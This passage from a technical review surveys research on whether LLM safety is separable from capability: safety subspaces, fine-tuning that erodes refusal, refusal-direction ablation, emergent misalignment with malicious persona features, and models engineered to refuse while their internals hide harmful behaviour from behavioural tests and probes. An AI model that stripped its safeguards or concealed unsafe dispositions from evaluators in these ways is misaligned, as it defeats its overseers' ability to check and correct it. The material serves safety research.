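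The evidence from the three larger models is weaker. Their utility differs from the controls by only one point, which is about the sampling error of the test, except that Qwen2.5 3B scores 68% against 65% for both controls when three quarters of the directions are kept. Harmfulness rose more than in the controls in all three models, so the leading directions might matter more for harm than for mathematics in these models. But the Llama 2 7B figures should be treated with caution, because all six control scores for harmfulness in the three smallest subspaces are identical to those in the next experiment, which used different training data.

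### Removing the subspace from a mixed update

In the second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the update inside the subspace. As they removed more directions, harmfulness and utility fell together. If the subspace were specific to safety, harmfulness should have fallen much faster than utility. Removing the leading directions reduced utility more than removing random ones did, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate in both cases.

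The published table for this experiment seems to show the opposite operation, keeping the part inside the subspace. Its caption describes it that way, and its scores rise with the size of the subspace. Even so, the leading directions don't consistently affect harmfulness more than mathematics. With a quarter of the directions kept, Llama 3.2 1B scored 20% in mathematics with the leading directions and 16% with either control, while its harmfulness was 2.90 each time. Qwen2.5 7B scored 75% in mathematics each time, but its harmfulness was 1.55 with the leading directions and about 1.4 with the controls.

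In these experiments, utility mostly means newly learned skill at grade-school mathematics. In the two Qwen models that Ponkshe and colleagues checked for side effects, MMLU accuracy stayed within about a point across all the projections, and over-refusal stayed between 3% and 6%. They therefore found that harmful behaviour is entangled with a new skill learned in the same round of training. They did not show that removing the harmful behaviour would reduce the model's general knowledge.

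### Comparing the updates with each other

Safety might also occupy directions outside the leading part of the alignment update. In the third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the main directions of different updates. For updates $A$ and $B$, let the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be the leading output directions that hold a chosen share of each update's energy, and let $k_A$ and $k_B$ be the number of directions in each. The overlap is

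$$\text{MSO}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert Q_A^\top Q_B\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_A,k_B)}.$$

The overlap between two subspaces is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. Random subspaces of dimensions $k_A$ and $k_B$ in a $d$-dimensional space have an average overlap of $\max(k_A,k_B)/d$, so with dimensions of 20 and 30 in a 100-dimensional space, they would overlap by 0.3 on average.

Alignment makes a model safer and harmful fine-tuning makes it less safe. If both worked through a safety subspace, their updates should overlap more than other pairs of updates, since reversing an update doesn't change its subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues found that all the pairs overlapped more than chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. The closest pair was the useful and harmful updates in the aligned models, and the useful and safety updates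 in the models they had safety-tuned themselves. The same overall pattern appeared when they safety-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with DPO.

This is good evidence against a safety subspace that dominates all these updates, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The useful and harmful updates might overlap whatever their content because they came from the same starting model and similar short training runs, while the companies' alignment updates came from much broader training. The safety-tuned models are a closer match, but they were still quite harmful. Safety tuning lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the official chat version, so that update may have contained little that makes a model safer.

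The measure also compares only output directions. Suppose one update makes a model decline requests for weapons, and another makes it decline requests with missing information. Both could write along the same refusal direction $u$ while reading different input directions $v$. The overlap ignores $v$, where much of what makes the first update a safety update would lie.

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) also supports the idea that many kinds of training share directions. It analysed more than 1,200 models, including about 500 LoRA updates of Mistral 7B for different tasks. Models with the same architecture shared a few directions that accounted for most of the variation in their weights. It is therefore unsurprising that a mathematics update and a harmful one overlap.

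*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) addresses this question theoretically. If safety were confined to a small fixed subspace and fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, unrelated training would almost always barely change the weights within that subspace. The paper reports that real fine-tuning systematically violates this prediction. But real updates aren't random, so a small safety subspace could still exist if ordinary training tends to move the weights along it.

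### The same comparison in activations

In the fourth experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets through their models. They recorded the activations at the last generated token and compared the subspaces those activations occupied. Every pair of subspaces overlapped more than would be expected by chance. In some cases, a harmful dataset overlapped more with mathematics than with the other harmful dataset.

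This doesn't contradict the probing and ablation studies. If two sets of activations each occupy 100 perpendicular directions and share 99 of them, their overlap is 0.99, but the remaining direction could still separate them perfectly. They could also occupy the same subspace but have different averages within it, and a difference-in-means direction is calculated from that difference. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along a direction can control refusal in a particular model, but they claim this doesn't establish a stable subspace that encodes safety alone.

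### How a few weights can be separable when no subspace is

Pruning studies have found small sets of weights whose removal damages refusal or harmful generation much more than general skill. A small hypothetical example shows how this can happen without a safety subspace. Suppose alignment changes a three-by-three weight matrix by

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 & 10\\ 10 & 1 & 10\\ 10 & 10 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

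where refusal depends on the three 1s and mathematics depends on the six 10s. Undoing the change to the three diagonal weights removes refusal and leaves mathematics intact, so the two are separable by removing weights.

The leading singular direction is $(1,1,1)/\sqrt{3}$. It holds 73% of the energy of $\Delta$, nearly all of it from the mathematics weights. Harmful fine-tuning that cancels the three 1s is the update $-I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For any projection $P$ onto $k$ directions,

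$$\frac{\lVert P(-I)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert -I\rVert_F^2} = \frac{k}{3}.$$

Any single direction captures exactly a third of the harmful update. The safety weights are few, but they appear in every row and column, so they don't fit in a smaller subspace.

In a real 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, one weight from each row and column would be only 0.024% of the weights but would span all 4,096 output directions. Orgad and colleagues pruned even fewer, at most 0.001%. In a matrix of that size, that would be about 170 weights, spanning at most 170 output directions. But singular value decomposition ranks directions by how much training changed the weights, so those directions would not necessarily come first.

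Model size may also explain some of the disagreement. Orgad and colleagues found harmful generation easiest to separate from utility in Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion parameters or more, while Ponkshe and colleagues tested no models with more than 7 billion.

However, scattered weights may not form a stable safety region. Li and colleagues also compared safety neurons and safety-critical weights in LoRA updates across ten datasets. The neuron lists overlapped by 0.48 to 0.62, but by only 0.14 to 0.19 after they removed the neurons that mattered for utility. For LoRA weights, the highest overlap fell from 0.45 to 0.09. Much of the overlap therefore seems to serve general skill, as with single weights.

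### Smaller subspaces and other ways to choose them

Ponkshe and colleagues' results support the claim that the leading directions of a training update don't isolate safety. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites these results as evidence for a broader claim, that safety is highly entangled with general learning. They don't establish this, because smaller subspaces, or ones chosen for their role in safety, could still isolate safety better.

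Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the main contrary evidence in *LoX*. They trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on preference data from Bai and colleagues. Keeping only the six leading directions of the update in each weight matrix preserved the model's safety. When they fine-tuned such models on mathematics, the leading directions' share of the total weight change fell most in the models that lost the most safety.

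Perin and colleagues then strengthened the six directions before fine-tuning. After mathematics training, 0% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 11% without the strengthening, and GSM8K accuracy was 36.5%, compared with 37.1%. After training on ordinary instructions, 7% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 52% without the strengthening.

Six directions is far fewer than Ponkshe and colleagues tested in most matrices, since their smallest subspace, 1%, comes to about 40 directions in a matrix with 4,096. The six-direction results show that these directions are enough for safety, but not that they are specific to it. The training data included helpfulness comparisons, so the same directions may also hold much of what the model learned about being helpful. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the training gradient from a single refusal example spans nearly the same small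 subspace as gradients from a whole batch of safety examples. This means safety training is low-dimensional, but other kinds of training might use the same dimensions.

The failure to find a safety subspace could also be due to the search method. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) proves that, in an idealised model where activations are sparse sums of concepts, sparse autoencoder features can recover the safety subspace as accurately as desired, while direct identification in the original space always leaves some error. If real models are similar, a safety subspace could exist even if singular value decomposition doesn't find it.

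*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) introduces GuardSpace, a defence that restricts fine-tuning with a projection designed to prevent harmful shifts in activations. Removing the projection raised the harmfulness score after fine-tuning from 3.6% to 52% but barely changed accuracy on the new task, from 28.0% to 28.6%. A linear constraint therefore protected safety with almost no loss of accuracy on the new task, which the leading directions had failed to do.

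Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, independently tested a projection like Safe LoRA's on Llama 3.1 8B. As a control, they shrank each fine-tuning update to the same size as its projection without changing its direction. After two ordinary kinds of harmful fine-tuning, the projected models refused 88–96% and 80–94% of harmful requests, compared with 48–78% and 28–70% for the shrunken ones. Projecting onto the alignment directions therefore preserves refusal better than shrinking alone. But the projection left only 8–17% of the update's size, and the training data was entirely harmful, so this comparison doesn't show whether a useful skill would survive.

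When Lee and colleagues tested updates designed to resist a different repair, shrinking the updates worked just as well as projecting them. Some of the benefit of subspace defences may therefore come simply from limiting the update. That could help explain why defences with nearly opposite rules are both reported to work. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes AsFT as keeping each training step in line with the safety subspace, while Ponkshe and colleagues describe SaLoRA as keeping changes perpendicular to existing safety features.

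Lee and colleagues also removed the leading directions of the fine-tuning update instead of those of the alignment update. In models trained on useful data with 5–35% harmful examples, removing four directions restored refusal to 98–100%, though ordinary changes to the training weakened a similar repair. When they removed only as many directions as each model needed, the models kept 98% of their improvement at predicting reference answers, but only 28% of their improvement at writing answers that resembled them. The harm was therefore almost completely separable from the new skill by the first measure, but not by the second.

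## What remains when fine-tuning removes safety training

Further training often makes a chat model less safe, even when nobody intends it to. Researchers can use this to study separability by checking which functions the training damages. Refusal is easily lost, while knowledge and general skill mostly stay. But after some narrow training, the model still refuses harmful requests yet gives malicious answers to innocent questions. Those results suggest that being a good assistant and avoiding harm have something in common, even though refusal works separately.

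### How refusal erodes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the chat version of Llama 2 7B, then had GPT-4 grade their answers to 330 harmful requests. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples raised the share of answers with the worst grade from 2% to about 90% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from almost zero to 80% in Llama 2. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data also raised the share, from about 5% to 24–32% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from under 1% to 12–19% in Llama 2.

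Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations for the damage from harmless data. The model may forget its safety training, or helpfulness and harmlessness may be in tension, so that training for one weakens the other. If forgetting were the whole explanation, reminding the model to refuse should help. Fine-tuning on one of the harmless datasets raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 32%. When the researchers mixed refusals into that dataset, the rate rose only to about 20–22%, but adding four times as many refusals brought no further gain. Forgetting therefore seems to be part of the explanation. The remaining damage could come from a real tension, or the added refusals may have been a poor substitute for the original safety training.

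Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at where in a response safety training has its effect. They took harmful answers $y$ to requests $x$ and compared the chat model's prediction for each token $k$ with the base model's:

$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\,\big\|\,P_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

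The KL divergence between the two models' predictions is zero when the predictions are identical. In Llama 2 and Gemma, it was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

A base model also behaves safely once a refusal has begun. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses to 69% of requests, but to only 2% when researchers started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". People who begin a sentence that way seldom go on to help, and the model had learned this pattern in pretraining. Safety training therefore only has to make the model start refusing. Chat models, which have had safety training, still gave harmful responses more than half the time when researchers started their responses with enough of a harmful answer. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the models' predictions most for the first few tokens of a response.

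On this account, fine-tuning removes refusal easily because it only has to change one early decision. But the chat models had also learned to open every reply in the style of an assistant, so some of the early divergence may be unrelated to safety.

Later work shows that safety training doesn't have to be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and that the gain continued well past the opening tokens. Models also continue to recognize harm partway through a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn partway through a response. Activations at the inserted marker distinguished harmful from harmless responses, increasingly well as the response got longer, while activations at ordinary generated tokens were much less informative.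 The harm signal that *Bleeding Pathways* found fading during generation may therefore still be present but hard to read at most tokens.

### What safety training leaves in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined the internals of GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, before and after preference training. They used DPO to make it write less toxic text (abuse and obscenity). Such text is a narrow kind of harmful output, and GPT-2 has no refusal behavior to measure.

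The output of the neurons in one layer is a weighted sum,

$$\sum_i m_i\,v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i\cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the incoming activation, $k_i$ determines when neuron $i$ becomes active, $v_i$ is what it writes, and $\sigma$ is close to zero for negative inputs. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose $v_i$ promoted toxic words. DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, yet these vectors hardly changed, and neither did any other part of the network. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset in $x$ that made the toxic neurons less active.

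A small offset can be enough to suppress a toxic neuron. Suppose the neuron has $k = (1, 0)$ and the incoming activation is $(0.3, 2)$. Their dot product is 0.3, so the neuron is active. Adding an offset of $(-0.5, 0)$ to the activation changes the dot product to −0.2, which makes the neuron almost inactive but leaves $v$ unchanged.

To confirm that the model could still produce toxic text, Lee and colleagues made seven toxic neurons more sensitive to their inputs. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, but perplexity stayed at 23.3, up from 21.7 before DPO. The toxicity and the slight loss of fluency were therefore separable in this model.

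Yang and colleagues found that the toxic neurons are only a small part of how DPO works. After DPO, just over half of neurons contributed less to toxicity, and the rest contributed more. Copying the new activations of only the neurons that contributed less reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model. This corrects Lee and colleagues' account of the mechanism but not their finding that the ability to produce toxic text survives. Making a few neurons more active can bring toxicity back even if training did not reduce it mainly by making them less active.

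Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied refusal in a small network trained on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with something to perform it on, and only some combinations counted as unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb". Safety training taught the network to give a single fixed output for unsafe inputs. If that training changes a weight matrix from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, the new output for an activation $a$ is

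$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + \Delta W a.$$

For safe inputs, $\Delta W a$ was close to zero, so the network processed them almost as before. For unsafe inputs, it was larger and pointed in directions that $W$ hardly used. The activations for safe and unsafe inputs therefore formed separate clusters. When Jain and colleagues added more of $\Delta W$ than training had, the network resisted jailbreaks better and still did well on safe inputs. By these tests, refusal is an addition largely separable from the network's other skills.

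Successful jailbreaks produced activations that were similar to those of safe inputs, so $\Delta W$ had little effect on them. Fine-tuning that shifts the activations for harmful requests could weaken refusal in the same way, even with the refusal weights frozen, though Jain and colleagues didn't test this.

The artificial task makes a clean separation more likely, because producing one fixed output is much simpler than deciding how to answer a sensitive question. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but they compared base models with chat models, which had been trained for helpfulness as well as safety.

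### How capable the models remain

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to a model's dangerous knowledge once it no longer refuses requests. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards from most of these models both by fine-tuning and by ablating the refusal direction.

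Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons. Without safeguards, they complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related biology hardly changed, so this knowledge is separable from refusal. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% in the smallest Llama to 85% in the largest.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply compliance by accuracy to estimate a model's effective dangerous capability. At 95% compliance, for example, the smallest Llama would score $0.95 \times 0.55 \approx 0.52$ and the largest $0.95 \times 0.85 \approx 0.81$. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so the gap between the safe and unsafe versions widens as models grow, which can't be seen by testing the original models alone.

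The score is only a rough guide to harmful generation, because the multiple-choice questions are harmless and picking the right option is easier than writing usable instructions. Dombrowski and colleagues say their measure may overestimate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

A separate model graded answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuned models scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, with smaller losses in larger models, while ablating refusal had almost no effect. Fine-tuning on safe responses also lowered quality, so the small training sets probably caused the drop, rather than the loss of refusal. The drop therefore doesn't show that refusal supports good answers.

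### Models that refuse but turn malicious

Emergent misalignment damages other parts of harmlessness. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The original model gave no misaligned answers to a set of innocent questions, but the fine-tuned model gave them to 20% of the questions. It said AI should enslave humans, and it told a bored user to look through the medicine cabinet for expired pills. The newer GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, gave such answers about half the time.

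The researchers compared this model with one they had fine-tuned to stop refusing.

| Model | Harmful requests | Innocent questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | refuses | no misaligned answers |
| Trained on insecure code | usually refuses | 20% misaligned answers |
| Trained to stop refusing | complies | no similar misalignment |

This is a double dissociation by training. A model can lose refusal and stay benign towards its users, or turn malicious and still refuse.

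*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports another control that suggests what the malicious model had learned. The insecure code stayed the same, but the requests were changed so that the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class. This prevented the broad misalignment, so the code's content can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues propose that the assistant's apparent intent matters.

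The difference can also be described in terms of helpfulness. Flawed code helps the user in the teaching example but fails a user who asked for a working program. Similarly, the model trained to stop refusing learned to give people what they asked for. So training on *unhelpful* answers produced broad malice, while training on harmful answers that did what the user asked did not. The GPT-4o replication in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* fits this reading. Training on insecure code raised deception by 23 percentage points, compared with 13 on the paper's general test of alignment.

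Safety training doesn't create this link. Betley and colleagues found the same effect in the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, although they had to embed their questions in code to get answers they could grade. In that format, the base model gave misaligned answers more often than the chat version.

### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They first showed that it doesn't require training on code. Training the model on wrong answers in any of eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics, made it broadly misaligned. Wrong answers to mathematics questions are unhelpful but rarely dangerous, so this result is further evidence that unhelpful training can make a model harmful.

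The researchers also trained a helpful-only GPT-4o, a version that had never learned to refuse, to give bad advice. Before this training, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, nearly all in a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, so training for helpfulness alone had produced a mostly benign model. Afterward, it was about as misaligned as the safety-trained model given the same bad-advice training, which shows that refusal training had neither caused the problem nor protected against it.

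To find what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle of GPT-4o. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They recorded each feature's average activity on the test questions before and after the bad training, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
2. They steered the original model towards each of these features and checked whether it became misaligned.
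3. They steered the misaligned models away from the features that passed, to see whether this made them safe again.

Ten features stood out. The strongest, which the researchers call the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In the researchers' main set of models, the increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features involve sarcasm or satire.

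GPT-4o may have learned many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. If so, training it on bad advice would strengthen a malicious character, because doing so makes the bad advice more likely. The model would then also be more likely to say other things that character would say.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose the tendency to write insecure code is $a + p$, where $a$ is specific to code and $p$ is a persona shared by all tasks. The tendency to give bad health advice is $b + p$, and $a$, $b$ and $p$ all start at 0. If training has to raise $a + p$ to 2, gradient descent increases both terms equally, so $a = 1$ and $p = 1$. The tendency to give bad health advice then rises to 1, although the training included no health data. Retraining on good code returns $a$ and $p$ to 0, which removes both tendencies. Retraining on good health advice until $b + p = 0$ gives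 $b = -0.5$ and $p = 0.5$, which halves the shared persona but leaves the tendency to write insecure code at 1.5.

The real model behaved similarly. The misalignment score of GPT-4o trained on insecure code fell to 0.1% after 120 examples of good code and to 0.5% after 120 examples of good health advice. After further training, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code.

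*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports signs that the structure exists before the narrow training. A model's activations on the test questions before that training could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The training shifted activations on the training prompts and the test questions in similar directions, as we'd expect if both depended on something shared.

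More than one feature contributes to the model's harmful behavior, and their effects differ. Amplifying the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, while amplifying one of the sarcasm features did produce errors. Training on different subjects also activated different mixtures of features.

### The helpful-assistant feature

The persona study looked at features that became more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) used the same sparse autoencoder to look at the 1,000 features that became less active. Many of the features that could make the misaligned models safe again are active on explanations, advice or answers to questions.

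Restoring the feature that had fallen most, which OpenAI calls the assistant persona feature, worked best. It brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model and kept incoherent answers below 1%, while restoring the other features made answers less coherent. The assistant persona feature is most active on instructional writing in web text and on the marker that opens the assistant's message in conversations. Answers steered towards it were clear, neutral and practical.

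Bad training weakened a feature linked to giving useful advice, and restoring that feature removed the model's malicious behavior. No feature for refusal or danger was involved. This is the most direct evidence so far that helpfulness and harmlessness share something inside a model.

Some features can restore alignment in a misaligned model, but steering the original GPT-4o away from many of the most effective ones made it misaligned only to a limited extent. When OpenAI suppressed the assistant persona feature, the answers became whimsical and abstract. OpenAI concludes that the restoring features protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona features drive it. A model can therefore stop sounding like an assistant without becoming harmful, so the assistant persona and harmlessness are at least partly separable.

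It's also unclear how much of helpfulness the feature represents. OpenAI did not test whether restoring it made answers more useful to users. If the feature represents a neutral, explanatory tone, restoring it could reduce misalignment just by making villainous replies less likely. The study also did not measure refusal of harmful requests, where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict most. The results support a shared feature at the level of character, but they provide little evidence about whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

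### Safe answers from unsafe internals

If refusal and character are separate, a model can pass a test of one and fail the other. It can also pass both tests while a problem remains. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad data into good data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still zero.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that such problems can appear only in certain contexts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, trained on mixtures of insecure code and good assistant behaviour, looked aligned on standard questions but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding. They gave more of these answers when the mixture contained more insecure code. The quick recovery that Wang and colleagues saw after retraining may therefore be less complete than their scores suggest.

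In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case by training three small models to refuse as reliably as the originals but to have middle-layer activations resembling those of an openly harmful model. They call these dissociated models. The table shows the share of harmful requests that led to harmful answers, first for the original model and then for the dissociated one.

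| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Small targeted change to the activations | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Activations copied into the original model | 0% / 17% | 2% / 55% | 13% / 43% |

Random changes of the same size produced harmful answers at most 12% of the time, so the dissociated models were not just fragile in general. Harmful fine-tuning also broke them in one-fifth to one-half as many steps as the originals. In the last row, the researchers copied each model's middle-layer activations into the original model, which then gave harmful answers it would normally refuse, so the activations alone carried much of the harmful behaviour.

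Jiang and colleagues also report that a probe couldn't distinguish the dissociated models from the originals. They had trained the probe on activations from responses, to tell refusals from compliance, and the dissociated models did refuse, which makes the result less surprising. The difference was visible at the last token of the prompt, but finding the direction that revealed it required a harmful version of the model for comparison.

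These results mean that a refusal rate measures how a model responds to the test requests, but not how small a change would make it respond differently. This matters most for models with public weights, since anyone can change those weights. But Jiang and colleagues created the weakness deliberately and don't claim that ordinary training produces it. When they ran similar tests on four released models with safeguards, only Qwen2.5-7B showed a clear sign of it. Steering made that model comply with 16 of 60 harmful requests, compared with 8 when it was steered in a random direction.

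## What separability implies for the alignment tax

If refusal depends on different parts of a network from knowledge and reasoning, developers should be able to make a model safe without making it much less capable. Training results partly support this. Several methods add refusal to models of 7 to 14 billion parameters while only slightly lowering benchmark scores, although plain fine-tuning on refusals can halve a model's reasoning accuracy. But part of the alignment tax comes from what developers want the model to do, so it would remain however the model's features were arranged.

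### Three costs under one name

Safety training can make a model less useful in three ways. The model can lose skill and get more math problems wrong. It can refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill bedbugs. It can also refuse harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb, which makes it less useful to the person asking.

Suppose a model receives 900 ordinary questions, 60 harmless requests that look alarming and 40 harmful requests. Safety training lowers its accuracy on the ordinary questions by three percentage points and makes it refuse half of the alarming requests and all of the harmful ones. It now fails to help with 27 + 30 + 40 = 97 more requests than before. Better-separated features could prevent the first 57 of these failures, but the model has to refuse the 40 harmful requests however its features are arranged.

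When an innocent hobbyist and an attacker send identical text, as they might with the pyrotechnics request, nothing inside the network distinguishes them, so the developer has to choose how much to help both.

Studies seldom measure all three parts of the alignment tax. *SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a training method for reasoning models, defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance, which covers only lost skill. Benchmark scores also combine the parts. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for safety, its accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic problems fell from 87% to 21%. In one example, the model gave a wrong total for the frogs in two lakes without showing any working. It also rejected harmless prompts, and a benchmark would record those refusals as lost skill.

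### Settling the conflict in the objective

An early approach was to write the balance between the goals into the training objective. The ranking that Zhang and colleagues use in Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization puts even an unhelpful safe response above any harmful one. For each pair of responses, the target is

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,I_{\text{more}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,I_{\text{less}} - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

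where $I$ is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and the subscripts refer to the more and less helpful response. A positive target trains the model towards the more helpful response. If both responses are safe, the target is 0.5. If only the more helpful one is unsafe, it is −1, so the model learns to prefer the less helpful response. The formula simply decides that harmful requests should go unserved.

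Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, in which another model judges answers to everyday instructions, and harmlessness by the share of safe responses to prompts that invite harmful content.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only (DPO) | 11.0 | 62.9% |
| Safety data only (DPO) | 4.3 | 96.9% |
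| Both, simply mixed (DPO) | 14.7 | 39.7% |
| Both, simply mixed (IPO) | 13.2 | 89.8% |
| Both, with the combined ranking | 13.3 | 95.2% |

Training on the combined ranking made the model almost as harmless as safety-only training did and three times as helpful, so most of the helpfulness lost in safety-only training could have been kept. IPO, a variant of DPO that avoids pushing preferences to extremes, achieved most of this improvement on the same simple mixture, without the combined ranking.

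### What one safety step costs

Other methods leave the safety objective alone and change the update it produces. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety loss, $g_c$ the gradient of a loss that measures some capability, and $\phi$ the angle between them. A small training step of $-\eta\,g_s$ changes the capability loss by about

$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\,g_c\cdot g_s = -\eta\,\|g_c\|\,\|g_s\|\cos\phi.$$

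If the cosine is negative, the safety step reduces the capability in proportion to the cosine. If it is zero, the step has no first-order effect on the capability, and if it is positive, the step improves it.

When the cosine is negative, a developer can subtract the part of the safety gradient that lies along the capability gradient:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{g_s\cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c.$$

Now $g_c\cdot\tilde g_s = 0$, so the first-order cost disappears. The safety loss still falls, by

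$$\eta\,g_s\cdot\tilde g_s = \eta\,\|g_s\|^2\,(1-\cos^2\phi).$$

The step therefore keeps a fraction $1-\cos^2\phi$ of its safety gain, which is 75% at a cosine of −0.5 but less than 10% at −0.95. To protect several capabilities, the developer subtracts the part of $g_s$ that lies in the span of all their gradients. Protecting another capability can reduce the remaining safety gain but never increase it.

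The measured conflict between gradients can be much milder than in these examples. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared the gradient of a user's fine-tuning task with an alignment gradient. The cosine was 0.02 when the user's data contained no harmful examples and fell to −0.16 as the harmful share rose. Even then, a projected step would keep 97% of its gain on the user's task. The conflict came from the harmful examples, so it was largely between goals.

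As with directions in activations, though, noise can make a cosine look closer to zero than it is. Suppose the true gradients have a cosine of −0.5, but each estimate contains random noise three times as long as the true gradient. The estimates will have a cosine of only about −0.05, and subtracting the noisy capability gradient will remove only a tenth of the real conflict. The cosine also depends on which weights are included. In one matrix of a small Qwen model, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* compared training gradients with the direction that undoes alignment. The average cosine was 0.029 over the whole matrix and 0.119 over the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most.

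### Where the first-order argument fails

The formula describes one very small step, and training takes many. The next term in the expansion is $\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the step and $H$ describes how sharply the capability loss curves. This term grows with the square of the step's length, and projection doesn't remove it. At a cosine of −0.95, a projected step must be 3.2 times as long as the original to gain as much safety, so the term is about ten times as large if the curvature is the same along both steps. If the model is already at a minimum of the capability loss, $g_c$ is zero and the whole tax comes from curvature.

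The damage also depends on which weights the step changes. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar expansion for the safety loss and reports that changes to fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in that loss. If capability losses are similarly uneven, two steps of the same length could do very different amounts of damage.

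Gradients also change with the weights, so a projection based on old gradients stops protecting anything. And a projection protects only the capabilities the developer thought to measure. Researchers see both problems when they train with the method.

### Orthogonal gradient projection in training

Sun and colleagues apply this projection throughout safety training. They compute reference gradients on a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers, remove those directions from each safety gradient, and recompute the references every few steps. Unlike methods that project only when gradients conflict, theirs also removes the shared component when the gradients agree.

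The table compares Qwen2.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning on safety data followed by DPO with the alternatives. Higher is better in every column. IFEval tests instruction following, and SimpleQA tests answering short factual questions.

| Method | StrongREJECT (safety) | WildChat (safety) | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| Plain safety training | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
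| General data mixed in | 73.2 | 35.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 70.9 |
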